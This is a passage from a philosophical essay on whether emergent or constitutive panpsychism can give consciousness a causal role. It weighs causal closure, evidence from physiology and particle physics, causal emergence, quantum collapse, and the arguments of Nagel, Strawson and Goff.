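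### The advantage over non-constitutive views

Roelofs thinks non-constitutive panpsychists lose the main attraction of panpsychism. The brain's large-scale physical properties consist in the properties of its particles. If the brain's consciousness does not consist in the particles' consciousness, mind is again separate from matter. An emergent thirst therefore cannot share in the particles' effects as an ordinary whole can.

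Inheriting causal power from the parts gives constitutive panpsychists an advantage over emergentists who think that the particles keep their experiences and causal roles. It gives them no advantage over fusionists, who don't need inheritance because, in their view, the person's experience takes over the physical roles directly. Fusionists still have to explain how this takeover happens, while constitutive panpsychists have to explain how the particles' experiences combine into the person's.

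Whether a whole inherits causal power from its parts also matters only if closure is true. Baysan notes that interactionist dualists satisfy the ordinary belief about thirst better than Russellian panpsychists do, because they give the thirst itself an indispensable role in moving the arm. Emergent panpsychists who reject closure can give it the same role. If the particles in a thirsty person's brain are not enough to make her reach, her thirst can help make her reach, and it need not inherit that power from the particles.

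## Is the physical world causally closed in the brain?

An emergent panpsychist who thinks a person's thirst has new powers must say that the particles in that person's brain would not have moved their arm without the thirst. Whether this is true is an empirical question, and most philosophers think scientists have more or less answered it.

The answer depends on the wording of the closure principle. Papineau (2005), in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, holds that any physical effect with an immediately sufficient cause has an immediately sufficient physical cause. Without "immediately", the principle would allow O'Connor and Wong's model, in which a brain state causes an emergent thirst that moves the arm. According to *Recent Work on Mental Causation*, E. J. Lowe rejected the version without "immediately" as too weak for this reason.

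The word "physical" is also hard to define. If it means whatever current physicists recognise, closure is probably false, since physicists will revise their theories. If it means whatever an ideal future physics will contain, nobody knows what closure means. Papineau thinks there are better options. One is to define the physical as whatever is neither essentially mental nor biological, but this is awkward for Russellian panpsychists, who think that charge may be a kind of experience. Another is to equate the physical with the microscopic, so that closure means microscopic causes account for every microscopic effect. This is close to what Goff calls micro-level closure, and Bruentrup and Rosenberg have to deny it.

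### The evidence from physiology

Papineau explains why the conservation laws of physics don't entail causal closure, though people often suppose they do. In Descartes's physics, the total "amount of motion", or mass multiplied by speed, stays constant. A mind could therefore change a particle's direction, but not its speed, without violating the law. Leibniz corrected the law to include direction and held that bodies change their motion only when they collide, which left minds no way to affect how bodies move. But Newton allowed forces that act without contact, and his followers posited mental and vital forces alongside magnetic and chemical ones. Even the conservation of energy, which physicists accepted in the middle of the nineteenth century, required only that a mental force return any energy it absorbed. A force that obeyed strict laws could do so, as a spring does.

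Papineau thinks that physiologists and molecular biologists supplied the decisive evidence. During the twentieth century they learned in great detail how nerve cells work, and found nothing that required forces beyond those that also act outside living bodies. Montero and Papineau (2005), in *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, present this as an induction. If there were special mental forces, long physiological investigation would probably have revealed them. It hasn't, so there probably aren't any. Montero and Papineau don't claim that physiologists have identified all the causes of bodily movements, and physiologists haven't.

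Goff argues similarly against dualism in *Cosmopsychism, Micropsychism and the Grounding Relation*. If fundamental mental properties regularly affected the brain, neuroscientists would find physical changes there without physical causes. They find none, and Goff calls this a strong and growing inductive case. His argument counts against emergent panpsychism as much as dualism, since it applies whether the thirst that interferes with the neurons came from matter or from microexperience.

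Papineau's argument counts against extra forces, while Goff's counts against gaps, which are events in the brain that have no physical cause. An emergent feeling of thirst need not leave a gap. If it makes a channel in a neuron's membrane more likely to open, the opening still has physical causes as well as the thirst. *Emergence, Downwards Causation and the Completeness of Physics* argues that the standard formulations of closure do not rule out emergent downward causation, and that a principle strong enough to do so needs additional evidence.

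Minds may also be able to have effects without exerting forces. Dimitrijević (2019), in *Causal closure of the physical, mental causation, and physics*, argues that the case for closure works only against mental forces. Lowe argues in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* that some emergentist forms of dualism are consistent with any plausible closure principle. He also proposed a model of mental causation without forces. Many separate chains of neural events lead to the movement of an arm. In Lowe's model, each link has a neural cause, so a scientist who examined the chains would find nothing missing, but the mental event makes it no coincidence that the chains converge on one movement.

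I doubt that this gives the thirst much of a causal role. If the chains would have converged without it, their earlier states already explain the convergence. Otherwise, the thirst must have changed something in at least one chain, and a scientist could in principle find out what.

A simpler reply is that physiologists may have looked for special mental causes in the wrong place. Montero and Papineau compare them to someone who never sees bats in his cellar but goes there only during the day. They answer that no other kind of investigation has found such causes either. But whether anyone should have noticed them by now depends on how large their effects would be.

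### How small an influence could go unnoticed?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), mental causation can conflict with closure even though quantum mechanics leaves some events undetermined. Some people hope this indeterminacy makes room for the mind. But if earlier physical conditions fix the *chance* of each event, then a mind that changes that chance violates a quantum version of closure. Such interference can be hard to detect because the events are still a matter of chance.

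Suppose that when a certain signal arrives, the microphysical facts give a neuron a 0.50 chance of firing, and that an emergent thirst raises this to 0.51. An experimenter knows the first figure. She wants a test that wrongly reports an influence only 5% of the time if there is none, and that detects this one 80% of the time. The number of independent trials she needs is roughly:

```
    ( 1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50)  +  0.84 × √(0.51 × 0.49) )²
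n = ----------------------------------------------------  ≈  19,600
                     (0.51 − 0.50)²
```

In 19,600 trials, the neuron would fire about 9,800 times without the influence and 9,996 times with it. The standard deviation of this total is 70, so without the influence the total would differ from 9,800 by more than 137 (1.96 standard deviations) only 5% of the time. If the thirst does have its effect, the total will exceed the upper limit of that range about 80% of the time. Detecting an influence a tenth as large, one raising the firing probability from 0.500 to 0.501, would require about a hundred times as many trials, or nearly two million.

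Isolating the effect of thirst is a bigger obstacle than the number of trials. Nobody can calculate from a real neuron's particles that its chance of firing is 0.50, so the experimenter would have to estimate this baseline by observing the neuron when the person isn't thirsty. Comparing two estimated chances takes about 39,200 trials in each condition. She would also have to remove the thirst while leaving everything else that affects the neuron unchanged. On the emergentist's view, the state of the person's brain produces the thirst, so the experimenter can't remove the thirst without changing the brain state. Giving the person a drink changes the chemistry of the person's blood, and putting the neuron in a dish changes the signals it receives. Either could easily shift its chance of firing by more than 0.01, and running more trials would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong difference.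 Successive trials on one neuron also aren't independent, because a neuron that has just fired is temporarily less likely to fire again.

A shift of 0.01 can be enough to move an arm. Suppose the person reaches whenever more than half of 10,000 such neurons fire, and that the neurons fire independently. Without the influence, about 5,000 fire on average, and she reaches about half the time. With it, the average is 5,100, two standard deviations higher, and she reaches about 98% of the time. A physiologist would notice that thirsty people reach for water, but he would already expect that from the effect of dehydration on the brain. Unless he knew exactly how large that effect should be, he couldn't tell that something had added to it.

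Physiology therefore gives us good evidence against large mental forces but much weaker evidence against small, coordinated influences. This partly supports the claim in *Dualism, the Causal Closure of the Physical, and Philip Goff's Case* (2024) that dualists have good resources for answering the inductive objection. But weak evidence against such influences is no reason to believe in them, and physicists have a different argument against them.

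### The evidence from particle physics

Carroll (2021) argues in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* that we already know the laws that govern the particles in a brain. These laws are part of the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. The Core Theory is an effective field theory, meaning that it applies only to interactions below a certain energy. *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) emphasises that such a theory specifies the domain in which it applies, so once it has passed tests within that domain, we can be confident that it will remain accurate there.

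Brains fall well within the domain. Experiments have confirmed the Core Theory for energy transfers of up to 10¹¹ electron volts, while chemical reactions in living things involve less than 10². Brains could be excluded on grounds of energy only if physicists had overestimated the domain's upper limit by a factor of about a billion. Carroll adds that any unknown particle or force strong enough to affect human behaviour would already have appeared in experiments.

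One equation determines how the complete quantum state of a brain's particles evolves, apart from the random results of measurements. The equation is also local, meaning that what happens to a field at a point depends only on the fields at that point and how they vary there. An electron therefore obeys the same equation in a brain as in a rock. Carroll concludes that strong emergence is incompatible with effective field theory.

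He also rejects the idea that particles in the brain might be packed densely enough for the usual laws to fail. A brain has about 10²⁷ particles, but its volume is about 10³² times the cube of the electron's Compton wavelength, a standard length in particle physics. That is about one particle per hundred thousand such cubes, so a brain is practically empty by the standards of particle physics.

This argument has a wider scope than Papineau's. If the Core Theory fixes the chances of everything that ions do, then even a shift from 0.50 to 0.51 is impossible, whether or not anyone could measure it. But Carroll allows that current data do not necessarily rule out laws that take effect only in large, complex collections of particles, because particle physicists typically study a few particles at a time. In his example, a particle's mass or charge could depend on its situation, including how much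 integrated information the surrounding system has. Anyone who proposed such a law would have to state it exactly, explain whether energy is still conserved, and give up locality. Bruentrup's automaton shows that a law of this general kind is conceivable, but it does not meet any of these demands.

Another physicist, Page (2020), drew a different lesson from Carroll's book *The Big Picture*. In *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings*, he writes that the book helped him realise that "we have virtually no direct evidence" about whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings, because physicists do very few fundamental experiments inside them.

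Page describes one effect that such experiments could have missed. A conscious perception seems to contain many more bits of information than there are kinds of field active in a brain, so he infers that what determines the perception is probably spread over many atoms. If it also acted back on those atoms, signals might cross the region faster than light. He estimates that a signal would arrive about 10 attoseconds (10⁻¹⁷ seconds) early if the region were three nanometres across, and about 300 picoseconds early if it were ten centimetres across. In principle, an experimenter could look for X-rays that left one side of the region too soon. Page thinks that the effect probably doesn't exist and that a definitive test is unlikely in the near future.

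He is right that the direct evidence is thin. But nobody has tested the Core Theory inside a volcano either, and nobody concludes from this that different physics might apply there. *Fundamental Laws and the Completeness of Physics* examines how far knowledge gained in controlled environments extends beyond them, and in most cases scientists are willing to extend it a long way. Emergent panpsychists can reply that brains differ from volcanoes because there is a philosophical argument that consciousness does not consist in anything physicists describe. How much this helps depends on how strong the argument is and on whether we should expect something that does not consist in the physical to change what happens physically. The historical record favours Carroll, since Newtonians once posited special forces for chemistry and life as well, and later scientists explained both without them.

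### Active experience without new behaviour

In *Causal Closure in Panpsychism*, Nešić (2024) argues that the closure principle is false, without relying on experiments on neurons. Like other Russellian panpsychists, Nešić thinks experience underlies physical dispositions, since the only intrinsic properties we know are those of our own conscious states. On this view, purely physical explanations leave out part of what causes physical events.

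This argument denies closure in the narrow sense, which is compatible with every neuron doing exactly what Carroll's equation predicts. It therefore supports constitutive Russellian panpsychists, and fusionists who posit no new behaviour. It does not help Bruentrup, whose view requires a person to change what her particles do. A philosopher who cites it to defend emergent powers has confused the question of what fills the physical roles with the question of whether those roles are enough to account for behaviour.

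Wang Shuaixiang (2026) agrees that the evidence for closure can't be used to choose between physicalism and some constitutive Russellian views, because the basic forces of physics might themselves be mental in nature. Wang instead defends physicalism by arguing that neuroscientists have found that the structure of experience matches that of neural activity, and that physicalists can explain this match better. Simpson (2024), in *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, replies to Carroll directly. On Simpson's view, the universe as a whole has mental properties that explain why nature is orderly without modifying the known laws or violating closure.

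Carroll objects that if the physical state fixes the mental aspect, a causal chain from the physical state through the mental aspect to behaviour is equivalent to a shorter chain without the mental aspect. The two chains yield the same predictions, but something can be left out of a prediction and still be a cause. We can predict that a lamp will light from the position of its switch, even though the current lights it. Russellians think of experience as something like the current.

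Carroll has a better argument against some panpsychists. Suppose that electrons could be "happy" or "sad" regardless of their physical state. Physicists have to count every state an electron can be in when they calculate how electrons scatter, so the extra states would change the predictions in ways that experiments rule out. A panpsychist can still hold that all electrons have the same experience, as a Russellian who identifies charge with a kind of experience might expect. But she can't say that their experiences vary in ways physicists have failed to notice, unless these experiences differ from ordinary physical states in some way she has yet to explain.

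### Causal emergence

In 2013, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi introduced a theory of "causal emergence", on which the large-scale description of a system can have more causal power than the small-scale one. This may seem to be what an emergent panpsychist needs.

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, explains the original method for measuring causal emergence. The experimenter puts a simulated system into each of its possible states equally often and measures how much information the current state gives about the next one. This is the system's effective information, in bits. She then groups the small-scale states into larger ones and repeats the measurement. If the second figure is higher, the system shows causal emergence.

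Consider a system of the kind they simulated, with four elements, A, B, C and D, each of which is on or off. At every step, A and B respond to C and D, while C and D respond to A and B. If both of an element's inputs are on, it comes on for certain. Otherwise it comes on with a probability of 0.3. Now treat A and B as one large element and C and D as another, and count a large element as on only if both of its members are on. The results are:

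| | Possible states | Effective information | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four small elements** | 16 | 1.15 bits | 4 bits |
| **Two large elements** | 4 | 1.55 bits | 2 bits |

The larger scale does better partly because it leaves out differences that have no effects. A pair with one element on has the same effect on the other pair as a pair with neither on. Grouping also reduces the noise, because a single element comes on by accident 30% of the time, but both elements in a pair do so only 9% of the time.

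None of this gives the large elements any power over the small ones. The 9% is just 0.3 × 0.3, and every element follows its own rule at every step. The comparison also changes how often the experimenter uses each state. At the small scale, both members of a pair are on in a quarter of her trials, while at the large scale a pair is on in half of them. If she uses the large-scale frequencies at the small scale, dividing the remaining trials equally among the pair's other states, the small elements also yield 1.55 bits, so the large scale has no advantage.

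Hoel acknowledges critics' objection to the original theory's assumption that all states are equally frequent. His new version starts from two more basic notions, how sufficient and how necessary a cause is for its effect. It also divides causation among several scales instead of picking a single best one. *Consilience in Causation* finds causal emergence with more than a dozen measures of causation, so the result doesn't depend on one formula. But it describes large scales as "simply dimensional reductions of microscales". Hoel likewise thinks one can reduce the large scale to the small one, though doing so loses information about causation.

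*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats the theory as a special case of coarse-graining, which means replacing many detailed states with fewer, broader ones. It reports that later researchers also require the broad states to predict the detailed ones to a certain accuracy. This requirement tests how good a description is, and a system could meet it without any of its parts behaving unexpectedly.

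*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* uses the example of a gas, whose pressure and temperature obey simple laws although its molecules collide in ways too complicated to follow. Nobody infers from this that the temperature makes molecules depart from the laws of mechanics. Hoel says that a room's temperature is a better answer than the exact state of its particles when we ask what caused a thermostat's reading, because many other arrangements of particles would have produced the same reading. This resembles Yablo's point that a cause should be proportional to its effect. It could help a physicalist or a constitutive panpsychist explain why we say a person reached because of her thirst, and not because of her particles. The emergent panpsychist, however, needs the thirst to do something that the particles would not have done.

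### Entanglement and collapse

Quantum entanglement seems more promising, because an entangled whole has properties that the separate states of its parts do not determine. Physicists can prepare two particles so that each gives the result "up" half the time when measured, yet the two always give opposite results.

In *Emergent Causation* (2012), Simon Prosser accepted that emergent causes violate closure, but used an imaginary case modelled on entanglement to argue that they need not violate the laws that govern the parts. To see how this might work with neurons, suppose that two neurons each have a 0.50 chance of firing, and that thirst makes them fire together without changing either chance. An experimenter would have to compare the two neurons to detect the influence, since no number of trials on one alone would reveal it.

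The Core Theory, however, also covers combinations of particles. It fixes both the chance that each of two neurons will fire and the chance that they will fire together. If thirst coordinates them more closely than the theory predicts, it breaks the laws of physics, and if it doesn't, the coordination is ordinary physics. Actual entanglement is also ordinary physics. It shows that physicists can't always describe a whole by describing its parts one at a time, which counts against a very strict form of micro-level closure. But quantum mechanics already describes the whole, and it doesn't give conscious wholes any special influence.

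In *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (2022), Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen explore a more radical possibility, that consciousness causes the wave function to collapse. In textbook quantum mechanics, a system can be in a superposition, a combination of different possible states, until someone measures it. The superposition then collapses to a single result, and the Born rule gives the chance of each result. Physicists disagree about what counts as a measurement. Chalmers and McQueen develop the hypothesis by combining integrated information theory with a mathematical theory of gradual collapse.

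The simplest version of Chalmers and McQueen's hypothesis fails because of the quantum Zeno effect, in which constant measurement prevents a system from changing. If consciousness could never enter a superposition, it could never have arisen in a world that lacked it. More complicated versions avoid this problem, and Chalmers and McQueen suggest that experiments with quantum computers could in principle test some of them.

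Unlike causal emergence, this would be a new power and not just a better description, but it would not explain why a thirsty person drinks. Suppose her brain is in an equal superposition of a state that leads her to reach for a drink and one that does not. Her consciousness would ensure that one of these outcomes occurred, but by the Born rule she would still reach only half the time. To make reaching more likely, her thirst would have to change the rule itself. Carroll considers a modified Born rule in which the chance of an outcome also depends on some mental aspect of the situation. He grants that it might affect chemical reactions in a brain without showing up in experiments on unconscious equipment, but he calls it a "wild modification" of physics. Its defenders would also face the same unknown baselines as before.

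Even the collapse may not need consciousness as a separate cause. If its rate depends on a system's integrated information, which one can define in terms of physical states, a physicist could write the law without mentioning experience. Someone who thinks that experience underlies integrated information could still say that experience causes the collapse, but no experiment with a quantum computer would show that she was right.

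## Is emergence from experience better explained than emergence from matter?

Suppose that physics is not closed in the brain, and that an emergent feeling of thirst moves a person's arm. Emergent dualists, who think that minds strongly emerge from matter without experience, can accept this too. On O'Connor and Wong's model, thirst can act on neurons just as well if dualists are right about its origin as if panpsychists are. If emergent panpsychists have an advantage, it must be in explaining where the thirst comes from.

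Explaining where the thirst comes from is different from explaining what it does. A mechanic knows why a running engine makes a noise, but the noise doesn't turn the wheels. Astronomers can measure the pull of dark matter without knowing what it is. Similarly, a philosopher might fully understand why brains produce thirst and still find no causal role for it, or be sure that thirst moves arms without knowing why brains produce it.

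### Nagel's argument

Thomas Nagel argued for panpsychism on the grounds that minds cannot emerge inexplicably. His essay *Panpsychism* (1979) has four premises:

1. **Material composition.** Living organisms consist entirely of matter, and any matter could become part of one.
2. **Nonreductionism.** Physical properties alone do not imply mental states.
3. **Realism.** Mental states are nevertheless properties of the organism.
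4. **Nonemergence.** Apart from its relations to other things, all of a complex system's properties derive from the properties of its parts and their effects on one another.

Nagel illustrates the first premise with matter from another galaxy. If someone grew grass in it, a cow ate the grass and a pregnant woman drank the cow's milk, some of that matter would end up in her child's brain. So if certain properties of matter explain the child's thirst, all matter must have them. By the second premise, these properties are not physical.

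The fourth premise depends on Nagel's view of causation. He thinks a true cause makes its effect unavoidable, and that regular correlations are only evidence of this. Given what heat and water are, water heated past a certain point at normal pressure must boil. Touching a hot pan obviously causes pain, but nothing physiologists know about the brain makes the pain unavoidable. Nagel infers that the brain's constituents have undiscovered properties that do.

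Anyone who rejects the fourth premise has to accept basic, contingent laws that connect complex states of organisms with mental states. Nagel grants this option, but says that mental states would then in a sense have no causal explanation, and adds, "I do not believe the world is like that". An emergent dualist believes it is, and can reply that many philosophers think contingent laws connect even an electron's charge with its behaviour. If they are right, no cause makes its effect unavoidable in Nagel's sense. The emergent dualist's law is still unusual because it applies only to very complicated arrangements of matter, which makes it inelegant but not incoherent.

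Nagel's argument also supports less than its title suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument is compatible with panprotopsychism, since the hidden properties need not be experiences. Nagel considers the possibility that mental and physical properties both derive from something that is neither. A bodily movement could then have both a mental cause and a complete physical explanation, because the mental cause, fully analysed, might be part of the physical cause. This is close to the constitutive Russellian's account of mental causation, which an emergentist can't use.

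### Strawson's argument

In *Realistic Monism* (2006), Galen Strawson draws the stronger conclusion that at least some fundamental physical things must have experience. He starts with liquidity, whose emergence is easy to understand. No single water molecule is liquid, but a body of water molecules is liquid when they slide past one another instead of locking into a lattice. This explanation uses only one family of concepts, such as shape, mass, charge and motion. Strawson argues that if matter has no experience, no explanation of this kind could show how experience emerges from it.

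Strawson compares getting experience from what is wholly without experience to getting something extended from mathematical points, which have no extension at all. He thinks both are absurd. One might reply that people once thought life could not come from lifeless matter either. Strawson answers that life, apart from experience, did turn out to be chemistry. He says that if a machine copied a child atom by atom, scientists could explain the copy's digestion and growth in physical terms, but not its experience.

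Strawson argues that if one thing emerges from another, something about the second alone must account for the first, whether or not humans could understand it. He calls emergence without any such basis "brute" and compares it to a miracle that happens every time. It would then be a lawlike miracle, which he considers a contradiction because a miracle violates a law of nature.

This last step is unconvincing. If a basic law links certain brain states with thirst, then thirst always arises in accordance with that law. Strawson could object that the law is not part of the brain state's nature, but the dualist denies that it has to be. Strawson allows that fundamental things have their basic properties for no reason, so the dualist can ask why basic laws could not also hold for no reason. He replies that if emergence can be brute, anything might emerge from anything, even concrete things from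 abstract ones. But someone who accepts one unexplained law doesn't have to accept every law that anyone can describe.

Strawson claims that experience cannot emerge in this way. He admits that his only further reply to someone who questions this is that his view is simpler. He argues that we know experience exists and have no evidence of anything that wholly lacks it. This is a reason to prefer panpsychism, though a much weaker one than the impossibility of the alternative.

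Strawson thinks the comparison with liquidity becomes acceptable if particles have experience. Human experience could then emerge from very different microexperience, as liquidity emerges from molecules that are not liquid. He concedes that this does not "advance our detailed understanding in any way", and he leaves open how small subjects could make up a larger one and how his view would solve the problem of mental causation.

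The comparison also suits constitutive panpsychists better than emergent ones, because a liquid is nothing over and above its molecules. Strawson objects to physicalists who say that matter produces experience as something distinct from itself, since new physical stuff would then appear whenever an animal felt anything. Emergent panpsychists face the same objection, because they say that microexperience produces thirst as something distinct from itself.

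### Predictable but fundamental

Nagel calls a property emergent if one cannot derive it from the properties of the system's parts. In the recent debate about panpsychism, a property is emergent if it is a fundamental property of the whole, whether or not one could derive it. To avoid confusion, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "radical emergence" for what Nagel had in mind. The two ideas are independent, which leaves four possible views of how thirst relates to what is more basic:

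| | Thirst consists in more basic things | Thirst is something further |
|---|---|---|
| **One could derive it from them** | Constitutive panpsychism | Intelligible emergence |
| **One could not** | Physicalism with a necessary link that nobody could deduce | Brute emergence, from matter or from microexperience |

Intelligible emergence may sound contradictory, because it seems that nothing we can derive from the parts could be new. Goff's *Against Constitutive Russellian Monism* (2015) gives divine creation as an example of intelligible causation. If an omnipotent God wills that there be light, it follows that there is light. Yet the light doesn't consist in God's willing it, and a complete list of what exists would have to include both.

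Goff proposes that human experience might relate to microexperience in this way, a view he calls "intelligible emergentism". Someone who fully understood the microexperiences in a brain could work out that there must also be a feeling of thirst, though the thirst would be a fundamental addition to the world. An emergent panpsychist of this kind can accept Nagel's fourth premise and agree with Strawson that emergence is never brute. The emergent dualist can't do either, so this would be an advantage over emergent dualism.

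A better explanation of how the thirst emerges would not by itself make the thirst a cause of anything. Goff concedes that if the micro level is causally closed, emergent experience apparently has no effects. If the particles' microexperiences are enough to move the arm, they are enough whether the thirst follows from them by logic or by a brute law. An emergentist can deny that they are enough, whether or not anyone could have predicted the thirst.

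### Strong and superstrong emergence

Bruentrup also argues that the panpsychist's emergence is easier to accept than the dualist's, but he appeals to kinds of thing instead of derivability. Emergence can stay within a kind, as when large physical objects emerge from small ones, or it can cross from one kind to another, which he calls "superstrong" emergence. For example, if a world contains only abstract objects, such as numbers, it seems unintelligible that some arrangement of them should produce a stone.

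Bruentrup thinks the dualist needs superstrong emergence, because on her view minds come from something with no trace of mentality. He thinks his own view needs only strong emergence, because experience and causal powers were there from the beginning and what emerges is a new individual that has both. He also asks how the basic particles in O'Connor and Wong's account could have a tendency to produce minds if they are wholly non-mental.

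Whether emergence crosses a boundary between kinds depends on where we draw the boundaries. Matter and minds are both concrete and exist in time, so a dualist could say that her emergence stays within the kind "concrete things". Strawson considers this reply in a footnote, and answers that the concrete and the abstract are also both kinds of real thing. He is right that we can always find some heading that covers both sides. But the choice of boundaries is a problem for Bruentrup too, because we can just as easily find a difference between things under the same heading. A thirsty person and an electron, for example, are both subjects of experience, but only the person feels thirst.

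So we need a further reason to count a boundary as important. The usual reason for separating matter from experience is that no physical description seems to imply that anyone feels anything, but no description of particles' experiences seems to imply that a person feels thirsty either. If this lack of implication makes emergence superstrong, Bruentrup's emergence may be superstrong too.

Whether a mind emerges from experience or from matter makes no difference to its causal powers. Bruentrup says an emergent mind's powers are not wholly novel, because particles already had causal powers, but the dualist also believes that particles have causal powers. On both views, thirst makes neurons do something they would not otherwise have done, and physiologists would find the same evidence for it.

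### Why not a brute law from matter?

Panpsychism was supposed to avoid strong emergence. Bruentrup himself raises the obvious objection that if human minds strongly emerge from microexperience, "we might as well be emergent dualists". Emergent dualism at least doesn't require us to believe that electrons have experiences nobody can observe.

The objection is strongest against panpsychists who accept brute laws. Compare two possible laws:

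- Whenever particles with certain microexperiences form a certain arrangement, someone is thirsty.
- Whenever particles with certain physical properties form a certain arrangement, someone is thirsty.

Suppose one law links thirst to particles that have microexperience, and another links it to particles that have none. Someone who knew everything about the particles would still need the relevant law to predict the thirst, and with it she could predict the thirst equally well in both cases. The first law seems to explain no more than the second, and it also requires us to posit microexperience.

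One reply is that a law generating experience from other experience does less than a law generating it from matter. It only adds one more experience to a world full of them, while the other law has to introduce experience into a world that would otherwise have none. In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, Goff makes a related point about constitutive views. Getting from brain physiology to thirst requires moving from third-person, quantitative concepts to first-person, qualitative ones, whereas getting there from microexperience uses first-person, qualitative concepts throughout.

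This is some advantage, but similar concepts do not guarantee an explanation. A person blind from birth has many experiences and first-person concepts, but she can't work out what red looks like. A panpsychist might say that she could if she knew the right microexperiences. Perhaps, but then the explanation would come from those particular microexperiences and what follows from them, not just from their being experiences.

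Similarity can still make a theory more unified, which is part of Goff's case that panpsychism is simpler than dualism. He compares panpsychism to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which many people consider the simplest account of the data even though it posits an enormous number of worlds. This is a reasonable point in favour of the theory as a whole, but it doesn't make the emergence of thirst any less brute.

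Panpsychists can instead deny that the law is brute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mørch defends a form of panpsychism on which emergence is partly intelligible, and argues that we should prefer it to fully brute emergence. We might be able to see, for example, why microexperiences in a certain arrangement must produce some unpleasant feeling, without seeing why it must be thirst, whereas a dualist could offer no comparable partial explanation.

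However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Panpsychism* notes that emergentists who think causation is intelligible have to make sense of how small subjects give rise to a large one, while those who are content with brute laws don't. So an emergent panpsychist can avoid much of the combination problem by accepting a brute law, or she can claim to explain thirst better than the dualist does, but it is hard to see how she could do both.

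Bruentrup's best reply is that we have reason to believe in microexperience anyway. He compares physics to chess. The rules define each piece, such as the rook, by how it moves in relation to the others. But a game also needs something to serve as the rook, such as a piece of wood, and the rules don't specify what it is made of. Physicists likewise define charge and mass by what they do, so Bruentrup thinks something else must carry these roles. The only properties we know that are not purely relational are those of experience.

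If this argument works, explaining thirst by microexperience requires no extra assumption, because the panpsychist already believes in microexperience. Bruentrup also claims that dualists have no adequate account of what carries the roles. This seems too strong, because a dualist can believe in quiddities that are not experiences. As Goff points out, David Lewis and David Armstrong were physicalists who believed in hidden categorical properties. A dualist can likewise hold that quiddities exist, though she cannot say what they are like.

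Even if electrons have experience, we still don't know how a person's thirst emerges. The need for quiddities is a reason to think experience is fundamental, but that reason would be equally good if no animals had ever evolved.

### Can subjects add up?

Constitutive panpsychists seem to have the best explanation, because they need no law of emergence. If human experience just consists in microexperience, nothing remains to explain once the microexperiences are in place. William James had already argued against this view. However closely a hundred feelings are packed together, he wrote, each remains "shut in its own skin". If a consciousness of the whole group appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling and a totally new fact. The hundred feelings might signal its creation "by a curious physical law", but nobody could deduce it from them.

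James's hundred-and-first feeling is more or less what emergent panpsychists believe in, curious law included. Constitutive panpsychists have to say that there is no new fact. The subject-summing argument, which Goff developed from this passage in 2009, is that they cannot:

1. For any group of subjects with any experiences, we can conceive of those subjects having those experiences without there being any further subject.
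2. If we can conceive of this, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, the experiences of the smaller subjects do not by themselves ground the existence of a larger one.
4. Therefore, the experiences of particles do not by themselves ground the existence of a person who is thirsty.

Chalmers's panpsychist zombies illustrate the same possibility. Constitutive panpsychists can hardly reject the second premise, because they usually rely on it to argue against physicalism.

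Sam Coleman argues that the idea of subjects combining is incoherent. He thinks a point of view involves having certain experiences and no others. Suppose one subject experiences only red and another only blue. A mind that contained both points of view would have to experience only red and also only blue, which is a contradiction.

A constitutive panpsychist can answer that a whole need not have every feature of its parts. A jigsaw puzzle can be red and blue although each of its pieces is only one colour. Likewise, a larger subject might have the experiences of both smaller subjects even though each of them has only its own. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why there should be a subject who experiences both colours at once. Nagel asked, "How could a single self be composed of many selves?" and suspected that the components of a point of view would not have points of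 view themselves.

The most direct reply to the subject-summing argument is that smaller subjects may stand in a relation that guarantees a further subject, just as bricks guarantee a wall when they are arranged in the right way. If so, we leave this relation out when we imagine the particles' experiences without any thirst. Goff, who regards subject-summing as the central form of the combination problem, and Gregory Miller have defended such a relation, which they call phenomenal bonding. *Against Phenomenal Bonding* (Siddharth 2021) responds to their proposals.

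It is hard to say anything about bonding except that it produces larger subjects. Explaining larger subjects by bonding therefore risks the emptiness of Molière's doctor, who said that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to put people to sleep. Nagel defends his own hidden properties against a similar charge by arguing that they imply their effects but the effects do not imply them. If subjects are bonded just when they make up a larger subject, the implication holds in both directions and bonding fails Nagel's test. Its defenders can still say that the relation has a nature that physics does not reveal, but they cannot yet use that nature to explain an experience such as thirst.

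Goff's 2015 paper argues against constitutive views in a different way. We can say roughly what it takes for there to be a table, namely particles in a table-like arrangement. A functionalist can also say what it takes for someone to be in pain, namely an inner state that bodily damage causes and that makes the person avoid the source of the damage. Russellians reject this answer because it leaves out how pain feels. Goff argues that they can then say only that for someone to be in pain, someone has to be in pain. If that is all we can say, pain is fundamental and does not consist in anything else.

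Russellians could reply that we grasp only part of pain's nature, and that the hidden part would show how microexperiences make it up. Goff answers that we can still ask how microexperiences make up the part we do grasp. That is a fair question but not a decisive objection, because the part we grasp might also consist in something more basic, even if nobody can say what.

If any of these arguments succeeds, the constitutive panpsychist loses both her explanation of where thirst comes from and her account of mental causation, because thirst cannot inherit causal power from microexperiences that do not constitute it. She could add a law linking thirst to certain microexperiences, but that would make her an emergent panpsychist, who must choose between epiphenomenalism, interactionism and overdetermination. An emergentist who already accepts interactionism has less at stake. She would lose her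 best argument against the dualist if nobody could ever deduce thirst from microexperience, but she could still hold that thirst causes an arm to move.

### Goff's changing answers

Goff has taken several positions on how a human subject could come from more basic experience. In 2009 he used the subject-summing argument to deny that panpsychism helps to explain consciousness. By 2015 he favoured intelligible emergentism, and relied on phenomenal bonding to make the emergence intelligible. He then defended the cosmopsychist view that human minds are aspects of a conscious universe. He introduced hybrid cosmopsychism later still, in *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*

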